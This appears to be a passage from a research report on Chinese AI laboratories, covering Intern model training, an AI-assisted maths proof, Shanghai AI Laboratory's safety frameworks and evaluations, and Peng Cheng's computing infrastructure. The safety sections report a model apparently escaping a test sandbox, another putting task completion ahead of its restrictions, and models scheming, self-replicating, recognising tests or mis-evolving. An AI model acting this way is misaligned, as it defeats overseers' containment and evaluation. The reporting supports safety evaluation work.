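Earthquake recordings, brain signals and the changing brightness of a star are long runs of numbers. Writing them out as text wastes tokens, and drawing them as a graph loses precision. The time-series encoder instead takes the raw numbers, cuts them into short segments, summarises the pattern in each one and models the relationships between segments. In Intern-S1-Pro, the length of a segment depends on the signal and how often the instrument took a reading, so the language model receives a manageable number of pieces from both short and very long recordings.

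The laboratory has reported inconsistent limits for the encoder. The Intern-S1-Pro report claims that it can handle up to about a million time steps, while the Intern-S2-Preview report puts the maximum at about 240,000 for the older model and 300,000 for the new one. Intern-S2-Preview can also forecast how a signal will continue, using a separate branch of the model that produces the predicted values directly instead of writing them out digit by digit.

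### Finding enough scientific text

Intern-S1's continued pre-training used 5 trillion tokens of text, more than half of it scientific. A shorter stage then used about 250 billion tokens, 180 billion of them from documents that mix text and images.

Much of the scientific text came from PDF files, which are hard to convert because of their equations and symbols. The laboratory ran every page through a fast conversion program and sent only the difficult ones to a vision-language model that was 20 times slower. The model processed 5 per cent of pages from archives and 3 per cent from the web.

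A strong language model labelled a sample of web pages by subject, and the researchers used the labels to train small, fast classifiers to search the rest. Human checkers found that the share of text from the desired fields rose from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent.

Intern-S1-Pro was trained on another 6 trillion tokens of text and image data. Captions in scientific papers often explain a result without describing the picture, so its researchers cut the figures out of PDFs and had other models write fuller descriptions, which produced about 270 billion tokens. The model that described the non-scientific pictures was based on a Qwen model.

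### Reinforcement learning on a thousand kinds of task

Post-training began with imitation. The laboratory generated several answers to each question, kept the best one and trained Intern-S1 to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning came next, with more than 1,000 kinds of task, including codes, board games, physics equations and chemical formulas. Each round of training worked roughly as follows:

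1. The model wrote eight answers to each question.
2. Automatic checkers scored them. For questions with a definite answer, fixed rules and a small checking model decided whether each attempt was right. For open-ended conversation, another model judged how close the answer came to one from a leading AI system.
3. The software threw out questions with a definite answer that the model had got right all eight times or wrong all eight times, because they gave it nothing to compare.
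4. Training made the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The laboratory calls the scoring system Mixture-of-Rewards, because it turns these different judgements into a single number. In simplified form, the training minimises

L = λ₁ · L(good answers) + λ₂ · L(bad answers) + L(variety),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The last term limits changes to certain tokens, so that the model does not settle too early on one way of answering. Without it, the researchers found, the model quickly stopped exploring. The full run lasted 600 steps.

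Mixture-of-experts models cause an extra problem at this stage. One program generates the answers and another does the training, and the two produce slightly different numbers. A tiny difference can make the gate select a different expert, so training then adjusts parts of the model that did not produce the answer. For Intern-S1, the laboratory froze the gate and used a training method less sensitive to such mismatches. For Intern-S1-Pro, it recorded which experts processed each token and made the training program use the same ones.

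### From 128 experts to 512

Intern-S1-Pro has four times as many experts as Intern-S1, or 512 compared with 128. Only eight work on each token in either model. The effect on its size follows from the figures for Qwen3-235B. If *s* is the number of parameters that every token uses and *e* is the size of one expert, added up over all the layers, then

s + 128e = 235 billion

s + 8e = 22 billion.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 120e = 213 billion, so each expert has about 1.78 billion parameters and the shared part has about 7.8 billion. With 512 experts, the total is about 917 billion, the size Hugging Face displays for Intern-S1-Pro. The laboratory rounds this up to one trillion. The number of active parameters stays at 22 billion.

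The larger pool is spread over many accelerators, and if the gate often picks several experts on the same one, that accelerator is overloaded while the others wait. Intern-S1-Pro therefore divides its experts into eight groups of 64 and takes the highest-scoring expert from each group. When each group has its own accelerator, all the accelerators get the same amount of work. But the gate can no longer choose the eight highest-scoring experts overall if two of them are in the same group.

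The new experts began as copies of those in Intern-S1. The laboratory tested two ways of distributing the copies among groups, using a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. In one, every group received copies of the experts that the old gate ranked first or second, and after 2,000 training steps the model was slightly better than the original. In the other, the experts ranked first to eighth went to different groups, and performance fell by more than 20 points. The researchers suspect that the top-ranked experts are the best trained, so every group needs some. The copies were nearly identical at first but soon began to specialise.

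The laboratory argued that science needs a very large model because each field has its own notation and ways of reasoning. It compared this to machine translation, citing earlier work in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of a model for one pair. Intern-S1-Pro outscored a specialised biology model on 17 of 21 tasks, with an average score of 52 against 39. The laboratory had also improved the training data, so this result does not show how much of the difference came from size.

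Shanghai AI Laboratory followed Intern-S1-Pro with Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model. The laboratory says the new model matches Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks with less than a twentieth of the parameters, and credits harder and more varied training tasks.

### Intern-S2 and scientific agents

Intern-S1 mainly answered questions. The laboratory designed Intern-S2 to carry out longer projects as an agent, a system that plans its own steps and uses tools such as a code editor or a database. For this, the laboratory collected about 215,000 programming and computer-terminal tasks from public sources. The model worked on them in isolated computing environments, and automatic tests checked whether it had succeeded. The laboratory hid the tests and deleted the projects' later history so that the model could not look up the solution.

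The laboratory trained one version of the model for reasoning and another for agent work. To combine them, it had a third version write its own answers, which were judged token by token by the version trained for that kind of task. By the laboratory's own measurements, the combined model scores about 2 points higher than Qwen3.5 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning and about 15 points higher on a test of factual recall. It scores more than 50 points higher on two specialised tests, one in biology and one in materials science, which suggests that the laboratory's own contribution is greatest in science.

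The laboratory has also looked for ways to add knowledge without retraining the whole model. Its "Memory Decoder" is a small extra model for one field that runs beside the main one. Each predicts the next token, and a third component decides how much weight to give each prediction:

p = (1 − λ) · p(main model) + λ · p(memory),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and can change with every token. A memory with 4 billion parameters raised Intern-S2-Preview's average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.9 to 60.3. Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-S2-Mobius*, present a related project, a 36-billion-parameter model that separates knowledge from reasoning in its design.

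### The Ghys conjecture

In 1995 the French mathematician Étienne Ghys made a conjecture about Anosov diffeomorphisms, which are smooth, reversible maps from a closed space to itself. At every point, they stretch distances in some directions and shrink them in the others. A well-known example uses a simple matrix to stretch a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) and fold it back onto itself. Ghys studied maps that are also holomorphic, or differentiable in complex coordinates, which is a much stricter condition than ordinary smoothness. He conjectured that a suitable change of coordinates would turn every such map into an algebraic one, similar to the matrix example, on a torus or one of a family of related spaces.

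Ghys proved this in two complex dimensions. Zhang (2026), in *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms*, proves it whenever the stretching or shrinking directions make up just one complex dimension. This settles the three-dimensional case, because three can only divide into one and two. The conjecture remains open in general in higher dimensions.

The proof has three main steps. Zhang first shows that the space has the overall shape of a torus and that the map behaves like a matrix map, without the extra assumption Ghys had needed to prove this. From three dimensions up, a space can have the shape of a torus without being a standard complex torus. Zhang's second step is to prove that this cannot happen here if the stretching and shrinking directions both vary holomorphically from point to point. In the last step, he proves that both directions do vary this way.

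Jiesong Zhang is the paper's only author. He writes that he used an internal version of Intern-S2 over several rounds of dialogue to help develop the ideas and arguments, then checked all the mathematics himself. He does not say which ideas came from the model. He and a colleague, Disheng Xu, were considering the question during earlier joint work, so the problem did not come from the model. The main ideas took shape while Zhang was a visiting scholar at the laboratory.

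A team at Peking University led by Bin Dong and Ruochuan Liu then checked the result. They used SHEAF, an AI agent they had developed, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The translation covers the paper's four main theorems and the earlier results by Ghys that the paper uses. Jiedong Jiang and Bin Wu carried out the work and checked the final theorem themselves. A human check is necessary because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

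The laboratory announced the result on 15 October 2026. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, the laboratory credited a team led by Xu, a professor at Great Bay University and a visiting scholar at the laboratory. It said this was the first time Chinese scientists had used a Chinese large model to solve a world-class mathematical problem.

The formal check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it does not show how much the model contributed. Zhang's account is evidence that Intern-S2 helped an expert with a hard research problem, but not that it could have found the proof alone or that another model would have helped less. If Intern-S2 is built on Qwen3.5, Alibaba also deserves some of the credit.

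### The Duanyan platform

The laboratory wants to apply this approach to other fields through Duanyan, a scientific research platform it presented at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. TV Santiago (2026), a Cuban broadcaster, reports that Duanyan supports researchers from the first hypothesis to the final experiment. The laboratory developed it in a programme called AGI4S Everest, and it replaces a 2025 version.

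After the Ghys result, the laboratory said it would turn the method into a mathematical checking tool within Duanyan. It plans to apply the same reasoning to other sciences with similar mathematical structures and add whatever works to the platform. Mathematics is a good place to start because a computer can check a finished proof, whereas checking a result in chemistry or biology usually requires an experiment.

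## What does Shanghai AI Laboratory do on the safety of frontier AI?

Shanghai AI Laboratory studies how advanced AI models could cause severe harm, builds its own models, and tests those of other developers. It has proposed a general principle for safe development, written a risk framework with the safety group Concordia AI, and built OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. It may be China's most capable technical evaluator, but it has no known legal power to inspect a private company's model before release, and it competes with some of the developers it would evaluate.

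### The AI-45° law

In December 2024 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, and three colleagues proposed the "AI-45° law", which says that AI should become safer at the same rate as it becomes more capable. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) plots capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, so balanced progress follows a 45-degree line. Zhou and his colleagues think AI is now far below this line, because developers usually build a model first and add protections after someone finds a weakness.

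The "law" is a recommendation, not a pattern that anyone has observed. In symbols, it asks for

ΔS = ΔC,

where ΔS is the gain in safety over some period and ΔC is the gain in capability. Yang and colleagues allow some departure from the line. They give no units for either quantity, though, and the angle depends on the units. If researchers rescaled their capability scores so that every gain counted double, a path at 45 degrees would drop to about 27 degrees without any change in the models. A developer cannot use the graph to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

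The practical demands are based on two warning levels. The red line marks the point where a model is so capable, and so poorly protected, that it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Yang and colleagues take their examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western experts: AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps people build weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives. The yellow line marks an earlier point, where a model is approaching the red line. A developer needs to do only basic testing until a model crosses the yellow line, after which the developer should produce stronger evidence of safety and adopt stricter precautions.

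The researchers also sort safety methods into three layers, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. The "approximate alignment" layer includes training a model on examples of acceptable answers. In the "intervenable" layer, people can trace a model's reasoning and correct it. In the "reflectable" layer, the model examines its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The researchers rated the laboratory's own InternLM at the lowest of five levels of trustworthiness, alongside Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They placed an early version of OpenAI's o1 one level higher because it did some safety checks while reasoning.

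### The risk framework

Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, worked with the laboratory to develop red and yellow lines into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They issued version 1.0 in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), of Concordia AI and Z.ai (Zhipu), adapt version 2.0 for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

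The framework has six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, tests the model, decides how serious the remaining risk is, reduces it, and assigns people to oversee the process. The red lines in version 2.0 cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control.

Since version 1.0, the laboratory has judged a model's risk by considering three things together: where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it can do without extra safeguards. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous inside a security company's closed system than on a public website, even though its abilities are the same. The laboratory uses this assessment to place the model in one of three zones.

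| Zone | Usual response | Response for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | Deploy with standard safety measures | Publish the weights, if likely modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow: tolerable with more protection | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, or give access only to approved users or through an online service |
| Red: unacceptable | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

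Open-weight models need separate treatment because most yellow-zone safeguards depend on the developer running the model as an online service. The developer can then check users' identities, block dangerous requests and answers, and watch where customers use the model. It loses all these controls once people can run the model on their own machines, and it cannot recall the copies. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower thresholds for open-weight models and to test the most dangerous version a skilled user could make from the weights. Safety training offers limited protection because an attacker can undo it with a little further training.

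Shanghai AI Laboratory has this problem too, since it publishes the weights of its Intern models. According to Tse and colleagues, one of the most durable defences is to remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. The laboratory would struggle to do this with its recent science models because they build on Alibaba's Qwen. It can filter the scientific text it adds, but not the data Alibaba used.

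The framework has no legal force, and developers apply it to themselves. Z.ai voluntarily took this kind of approach when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### What the tests found

The laboratory published its first results under the framework in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested recent frontier models in seven areas:

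- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself
- collusion between AI systems.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

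In February 2026 the laboratory issued version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The laboratory made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested whether one language model could persuade another. It also studied agents that "mis-evolve", or develop in harmful ways as they add to their own memory and tools. The researchers tested ways to reduce the risks and described the results as a preliminary guide to safer deployment.

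The reassuring findings of July 2025 are now out of date. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced in August 2026 that risk scores on Concordia's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An earlier report on the platform's results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, put the one-year rise in the highest score at 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude models had stayed at low risk throughout. Concordia's scores are separate from the laboratory's zones, so they do not show which models would now be in the yellow or red zone.

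The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 news report, cites researchers' finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a sealed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems during a test.

### OpenCompass

OpenCompass is the laboratory's platform for comparing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, report that it has hundreds of benchmarks for language and multimodal models, both open and proprietary. They compare its importance in China to that of HELM and LM Arena elsewhere, and note that it tests Chinese more extensively.

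Safety is one part of the laboratory's OpenCompass platform. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, lists two safety benchmarks that the platform took from other groups. TruthfulQA measures how truthful a model's answers are, and Adversarial GLUE measures how well a model copes with inputs designed to mislead it. The laboratory has also written its own safety benchmarks. SALAD-Bench covers toxic content, psychological manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. FLAMES tests whether models' answers in Chinese are in line with human values.

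Benchmarks of this kind have well-known weaknesses. Public questions can end up in the training data of a model, which then scores well by remembering the answers. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models are getting better at recognising tests, so the models may behave differently in real use. A set of questions also shows little about an agent that works for hours with other software, whose harm may come from a step along the way rather than the final answer.

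Zhou addressed the last problem at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He presented a plan to test a model's abilities, safety, behaviour as an agent and tool use in one continuous process, from development onward. This suits current systems better than a table of benchmark scores, but testing during development requires the developer's cooperation.

### How good is the laboratory's claim to be China's evaluator?

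Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who attended the conference and wrote the safety section of the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks the laboratory is perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier AI. His main reason is that it trains large models itself, so its engineers know how to run a model on many machines, examine its internal activity, compare versions saved during training, and tell whether a benchmark is contaminated. An organisation that only sends questions to a finished product would find it hard to acquire these skills.

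The laboratory's reliance on Qwen barely weakens this argument, because an evaluator needs to understand how a model works and how further training changes it, and the laboratory has plenty of experience of both. There is less evidence for Triolo's ranking. He bases it on the laboratory's projects and on Zhou's own presentation, and does not directly compare how well different Chinese institutions find dangerous behaviour. Tsinghua University claims in its web entry for the 2025 test report, listed there under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work, but it does not name them. Zhou, one of the report's authors, also has a post at Tsinghua.

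Triolo himself raises the more serious objection that the laboratory has too many roles. It develops frontier models, receives government support and has commercial operations, and it might also evaluate competing models. Companies could reasonably fear that it would judge their models harshly or learn from their unpublished methods. Evaluating Alibaba's models would create a further conflict of interest, because Alibaba supplies the laboratory's base models.

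Triolo also finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. Open weights partly make up for the lack of access, because once DeepSeek publishes a model, the laboratory can study it in full without asking permission. But by then everyone else can download it, and a warning comes too late to stop the release. The laboratory would also lose this access if more companies kept their best models private, as Alibaba has done with some of its own.

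Open weights also allow organizations other than the laboratory to assess a model's safety. Fangcun AI, a private Chinese safety company, independently assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun found large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of obeying restrictions.

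### A network instead of one institute

Britain and the United States each have a central government body for testing advanced AI. Triolo argues that China has deliberately chosen a network of institutions instead, as it has in semiconductors and biotechnology. In his view, Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing, while institutes in Beijing define the risks and write the standards. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance works on international evaluation standards. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, studies catastrophic risks and has its own benchmark.

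Other members of the network are closer to the government's regulators. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry and has evaluated AI products since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform tests for gender bias, violent content, offences against "public order and morality" and "anti-human inclinations". CAICT also leads an industry alliance. Companies have a commercial reason to take part in its tests, because they can show customers a good score. If Beijing wanted an official tester quickly, CAICT would be a strong rival to the laboratory.

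National safety standards come from TC260, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is separate from the laboratory's similarly named framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes the second version as non-binding and as the joint work of research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The article highlights the framework's call for an "AI safety assessment system", but warns that the science of measuring AI risk is immature in China and everywhere else.

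The laboratory has a voice in this process. Wang Yingchun, one of the four researchers behind the AI-45° law, praised the TC260 framework in a commentary on the regulator's website, calling its focus on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). The commentary shows that the laboratory has good relations with the regulator, but not that it has a mandate to inspect companies.

In a network, several evaluators can check one another's results, and one institution's conflict of interest matters less. But nobody is clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous release. China already requires some security assessments and is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, so outside testers may eventually get a stronger legal role.

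Leading Chinese AI companies have so far disclosed very little about their safety testing. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a SemiAnalysis review of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests in private. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese law does not yet impose duties based on how capable a model is.

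### What the role would be worth in a national project

The leaders of a national AGI project would need someone to compare the work of different teams, and they could not rely on each team's account of its own model. If the central government gave Shanghai AI Laboratory the right to test unreleased models, the laboratory could tell these leaders which methods worked, which claims were exaggerated and whether a system was too dangerous to develop further. It would gain influence over companies with better models than its own. This would give it part of the authority that an anchor needs, though the power to delay a model is much narrower than the power to allocate researchers and chips.

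The laboratory would find it hard to both lead the project and evaluate it, because it would have to be willing to report that its own technical plan had failed or should stop. The government could reduce this conflict by moving the testing staff into a separate body with its own budget and computing power. They would be more independent there, but would lose some of the daily contact with model training on which Triolo's case for the laboratory rests.

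## What do Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab contribute?

Peng Cheng Laboratory mainly contributes computing infrastructure. It runs the Cloud Brain machines, most of which use Huawei chips, and is building a network to connect computing centres across China. In 2021 it worked with Huawei to train PanGu-α, a language model with about 200 billion parameters. Zhejiang Lab's most prominent project puts AI models on satellites. Both labs would be useful to a national project, but neither has shown that it can build a current frontier model.

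### Three generations of Cloud Brain

Peng Cheng built the first Cloud Brain in 2019 with Nvidia chips and then switched to Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The speed of such machines is usually measured in petaflops (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second).

| Machine | Date | Accelerators | Peak speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain I | 2019 | Nvidia | 120 petaflops | Unclear |
| Cloud Brain II | 2019–2020 | 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 | About 1,000 petaflops | Serving researchers in February 2026 |
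| Cloud Brain III | Planned for late 2024 or early 2025 | Huawei Ascend 910C (planned) | Up to 16,000 petaflops (planned) | Took part in a storage test published in June 2026 |

Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further* (2019) reports that Cloud Brain II's first phase launched in November 2019. The project moved into a site of about 3,000 square metres in a Shenzhen industrial park in September 2020, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Slides by Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, titled *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, state that each Ascend 910 chip can do 256 trillion calculations per second, so 4,096 of them give about 1,050 petaflops. Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)*, the product page for the system inside Cloud Brain II, specifies that this is half-precision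 performance, meaning that the chips store each number in 16 bits. That works well for AI training but not for many scientific simulations.

Training runs reach only part of a machine's peak speed. At a third of its peak, Cloud Brain II would need about 23 days for the main text stage of training Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The 2020 machine is therefore still useful for training large models, although private companies now have much larger clusters.

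Gao also reports results from MLPerf, a standard set of tests of how quickly a system trains a model. In June 2021, 1,024 of Cloud Brain II's chips trained an image classifier in 39 seconds, while the same number of Nvidia A100s took 35. Gao ranked his machine first among 256-chip systems for training BERT, a small language model, but he compared it with Nvidia times from an earlier round of the tests. The results suggest that Huawei's hardware was competitive on short, well-understood jobs, but training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and the software has to handle chip failures during the run.

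Cloud Brain II was still in use in February 2026, when People's Daily's *中国の知能演算能力は世界トップレベル* (2026) reported that Peng Cheng used it to serve tens of thousands of researchers. That makes it a valuable public service, but a lab anchoring a national AGI project would have to take the machine away from most of those researchers for any large training run.

The status of Cloud Brain III is less clear. In November 2023 Gao announced that it would use the Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 petaflops, which would probably make it the world's largest AI computing platform (Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023)). Peng Cheng expected to unveil it around the end of 2024, according to China Economic Review's summary of Caixin's reporting (*Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*).

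At least part of Cloud Brain III exists. Huawei (2026) announced in June that it had come first in the IO500, a ranking of storage systems, with 2.8 times the previous record score. The test used 664 compute nodes, the individual computers in a cluster. Fast storage matters in training because a cluster must read huge amounts of data and regularly save copies of the model, but the IO500 does not measure how fast the accelerators calculate.

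Huawei did not give a peak speed for the AI chips. If 664 nodes were the whole machine, each would need to supply about 24 petaflops to reach Gao's target, roughly 12 times as much as a node in Cloud Brain II supplies. Either the test used only part of Cloud Brain III, or its nodes are far more powerful than Cloud Brain II's, or the machine is smaller than Gao planned. The ranking also does not show that the machine is in regular service. The IO500 has a separate list for production systems, and a machine from another Chinese manufacturer, Sugon (2026), led that list in June 2026.

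### How PanGu-α ran on 2,048 chips

PanGu-α is the best evidence that Peng Cheng can help train a large model. Its largest version had 207 billion parameters and, unlike BAAI's Wudao 2.0, was a dense model. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) report in *PanGu-α* that they trained it on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips.

Storing the model took about 750 gigabytes, and training it took several times more, because the system also has to keep track of how each parameter is changing. A single accelerator at the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore divided the work in three ways:

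1. It cut the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers each. Each server handled one stage and passed its results to the next, as on an assembly line.
2. It cut the large tables of numbers inside each layer into eight slices, so that the chips in a server could work on the same layer together. One complete copy of the model thus took 16 × 8 = 128 chips, each of which held about 6 gigabytes of parameters.
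3. It ran 16 copies of the model side by side on different pieces of text. After each step, the copies combined the corrections they had calculated, so that they all stayed the same.

To save memory, the copies also split the record-keeping for the updates between them, and the chips discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

Zeng and colleagues arranged the work according to how fast the chips could exchange data. Data moves fastest between chips in the same server, more slowly between servers in the same rack (a cabinet of servers), and most slowly between racks. Slicing a layer creates the most urgent traffic, so they kept that traffic inside a server. They put the stages on different servers in a rack and the copies on different racks, where the chips could exchange corrections while they kept calculating. MindSpore, Huawei's AI software, handled much of this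 automatically.

PanGu-α was an impressive engineering project for April 2021, less than a year after GPT-3, but Zeng and colleagues wrote that the model was under-trained, since its error was still falling when they stopped. They had moved half of the chips to other experiments halfway through training. The model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, little more than one per parameter. The developers of GLM-130B later concluded that their smaller model should have been trained on about 4 trillion.

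The largest PanGu-α predicted unseen text better than the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. But Zeng and colleagues ran a wide range of language tests only on the two smaller models, so the results show little about what the full model could do. Gao's slides compare the smallest version with CPM, a model of the same size that he attributes to BAAI. PanGu-α did better on 11 of 16 tasks with no worked examples and on 13 with several.

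Peng Cheng also built models for images, translation and graph data, and Gao says it was the first to publish together the code, trained model and training text of such a large Chinese model. What became of a later language model, Pengcheng Mind, is unclear. The laboratory's documented experience of large-scale pre-training is therefore more than five years old. Its engineers may have kept their skills by helping users of Cloud Brain, but running other people's jobs does not require them to choose a model's design or data.

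### Using government data without handing it over

Peng Cheng has also worked on training models with data that its owners will not share. Chinese cities hold large amounts of medical, traffic and police records, which could help a national project. Gao describes the laboratory's approach as moving the program to the data.

A developer first writes and tests a program on a small or artificial sample. The platform then runs the program on the full data in a sealed environment that the developer cannot enter. Before anything leaves, reviewers check the output, which may include a model's parameters but no original records. The data's owner can decide remotely who may use it this way.

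Gao presents this as a "data trust" for several cities, though he does not report how many have joined or what anyone has trained with it. Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them later, so someone who receives only the parameters may still be able to extract private records. Reviewers would have to test for this, which is much harder than checking that no files have left the system.

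### The China Computing Network

Peng Cheng's most ambitious project is the China Computing Network, which People's Daily says joins computing centres in more than 20 cities. The network is meant to let users in a city short of accelerators run jobs in another city where some are idle.

The network is at an early stage. Gao told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that the first stage was 70 per cent complete and that the full network might take 20 years, according to ITHome's *高文院士 WAIC 2026 发言* (2026). Webull (2026), an investment platform, carries a fuller account of the speech in machine translation, in which Gao sets out three stages:

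- In the first, the network gathers information. A database that updates in real time now covers 70 per cent of the country's computing power, and the National Data Administration, the government's data agency, uses it to see how each centre is running.
- In the second, closed groups of users, such as a manufacturer and its partners, will compute jointly across several centres. Gao expects this to take about five years.
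- In the third, the network will open to the public, once billing and management work well. That could take 10 or 20 years.

The network's main achievement so far is an inventory of computing centres' machines. This would be valuable to anyone planning a national project, who would otherwise have to rely on each city's claims about what it has. Peng Cheng can see which centres have idle chips, but that does not give it the right to use them. The owners include cities, telecom operators and private companies, and most have their own customers.

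The state is also testing a platform that would allocate computing work as well as monitor it. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, a Hong Kong news report from August 2026, reports that the platform has more than 60 per cent of national computing power under unified monitoring. It also describes Peng Cheng's plan for a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen, where demand is high, and Guizhou, an inland province with many data centres. The link will use a new hair-thin fibre with four channels for light, which raises its capacity more than fourfold.

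### Why distant clusters do not add up to one large one

Many computing jobs can move easily between cities. A centre in Guizhou can answer chatbot questions from Shenzhen, process satellite images or train a small model without help from other centres. Training one very large model across centres in both places is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data at every step.

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, while Gao gives the delay inside Cloud Brain II as 2 microseconds, or 2,500 times less. Chips that share PanGu-α's layers must exchange results several times in each of the 64 layers, so it would be impractical to put half of a layer in Guizhou. It is more realistic to put a full copy of the model in each city and combine the corrections after each training step.

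Even that requires a very fast connection. At half precision, one set of corrections for 207 billion parameters is about 414 gigabytes, which would take 33 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Suppose each city had a machine like Cloud Brain II running at a third of its peak, and together they trained on 2 million tokens per step. The calculation for each step would take less than 4 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

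The new fibre might provide a much faster link, which would shorten the wait considerably. Developers can also compress the corrections or let each site train alone for many steps before combining the results, though the model may then learn less from the same amount of text. Even then, the centres would have different chips, bought at different times, and a joint run can go only as fast as the slowest of them.

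Chinese companies disagree about how much these obstacles matter. In the China Securities Journal (2026), Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, said that a computing network has to account for the distance between data and chips and for what each job needs at each stage. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing power, was more optimistic, saying that a model developer could rent machines in two places and use them together over a fast private network. He thought that customers should build the system for combining the machines, because they care most about the cost. If he is right, large companies may not need a state laboratory to coordinate their computing.

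Very large clusters are hard to use even on a single site. Li Bin of Sugon, which has built a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that no large model could yet run on that many. He said that giving a model more chips did not improve its performance much, and that Sugon needed to work with developers on better algorithms. Leading Chinese companies had completed pre-training runs on Sugon's cluster with tens of thousands of chips at most. Linking clusters across a thousand kilometres would add another hard problem before engineers have solved this one.

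### Zhejiang Lab under Wang Jian

Zhejiang Lab, a joint venture between a province, a university and Alibaba, now does its most visible work in space. It announced the Three-Body Computing Constellation in November 2024, 16 months after Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, became its director.

Wang treats the constellation as infrastructure, much as he once treated cloud computing. In Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), he compares it to electricity, whose inventors could not have imagined washing machines and refrigerators, and says there is no hurry to decide what it is for. This approach worked for cloud computing because customers soon found uses and paid for them. It is riskier for satellites, which are expensive to launch and hard to repair.

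The lab is also interested in models for science. Shi Junhui, deputy director of its research centre for Earth and space science, argues in China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (2026) that the leading language models are still far from solving scientific problems reliably. They learn about science mostly from people's written descriptions of it. He wants developers to train models directly on scientific data, so that a model might find patterns nobody has written about yet.

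Shanghai AI Laboratory has moved partly in this direction with Intern-S1, which reads raw measurements as well as text. Its success with the Ghys conjecture does not contradict Shi, since mathematicians do most of their work in written symbols. A better test would be whether a model trained on telescope or earthquake data could predict something that a strong language model with ordinary analysis software could not. Shi makes a reasonable case for such a model but offers no results from one.

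### The satellites and what they can compute

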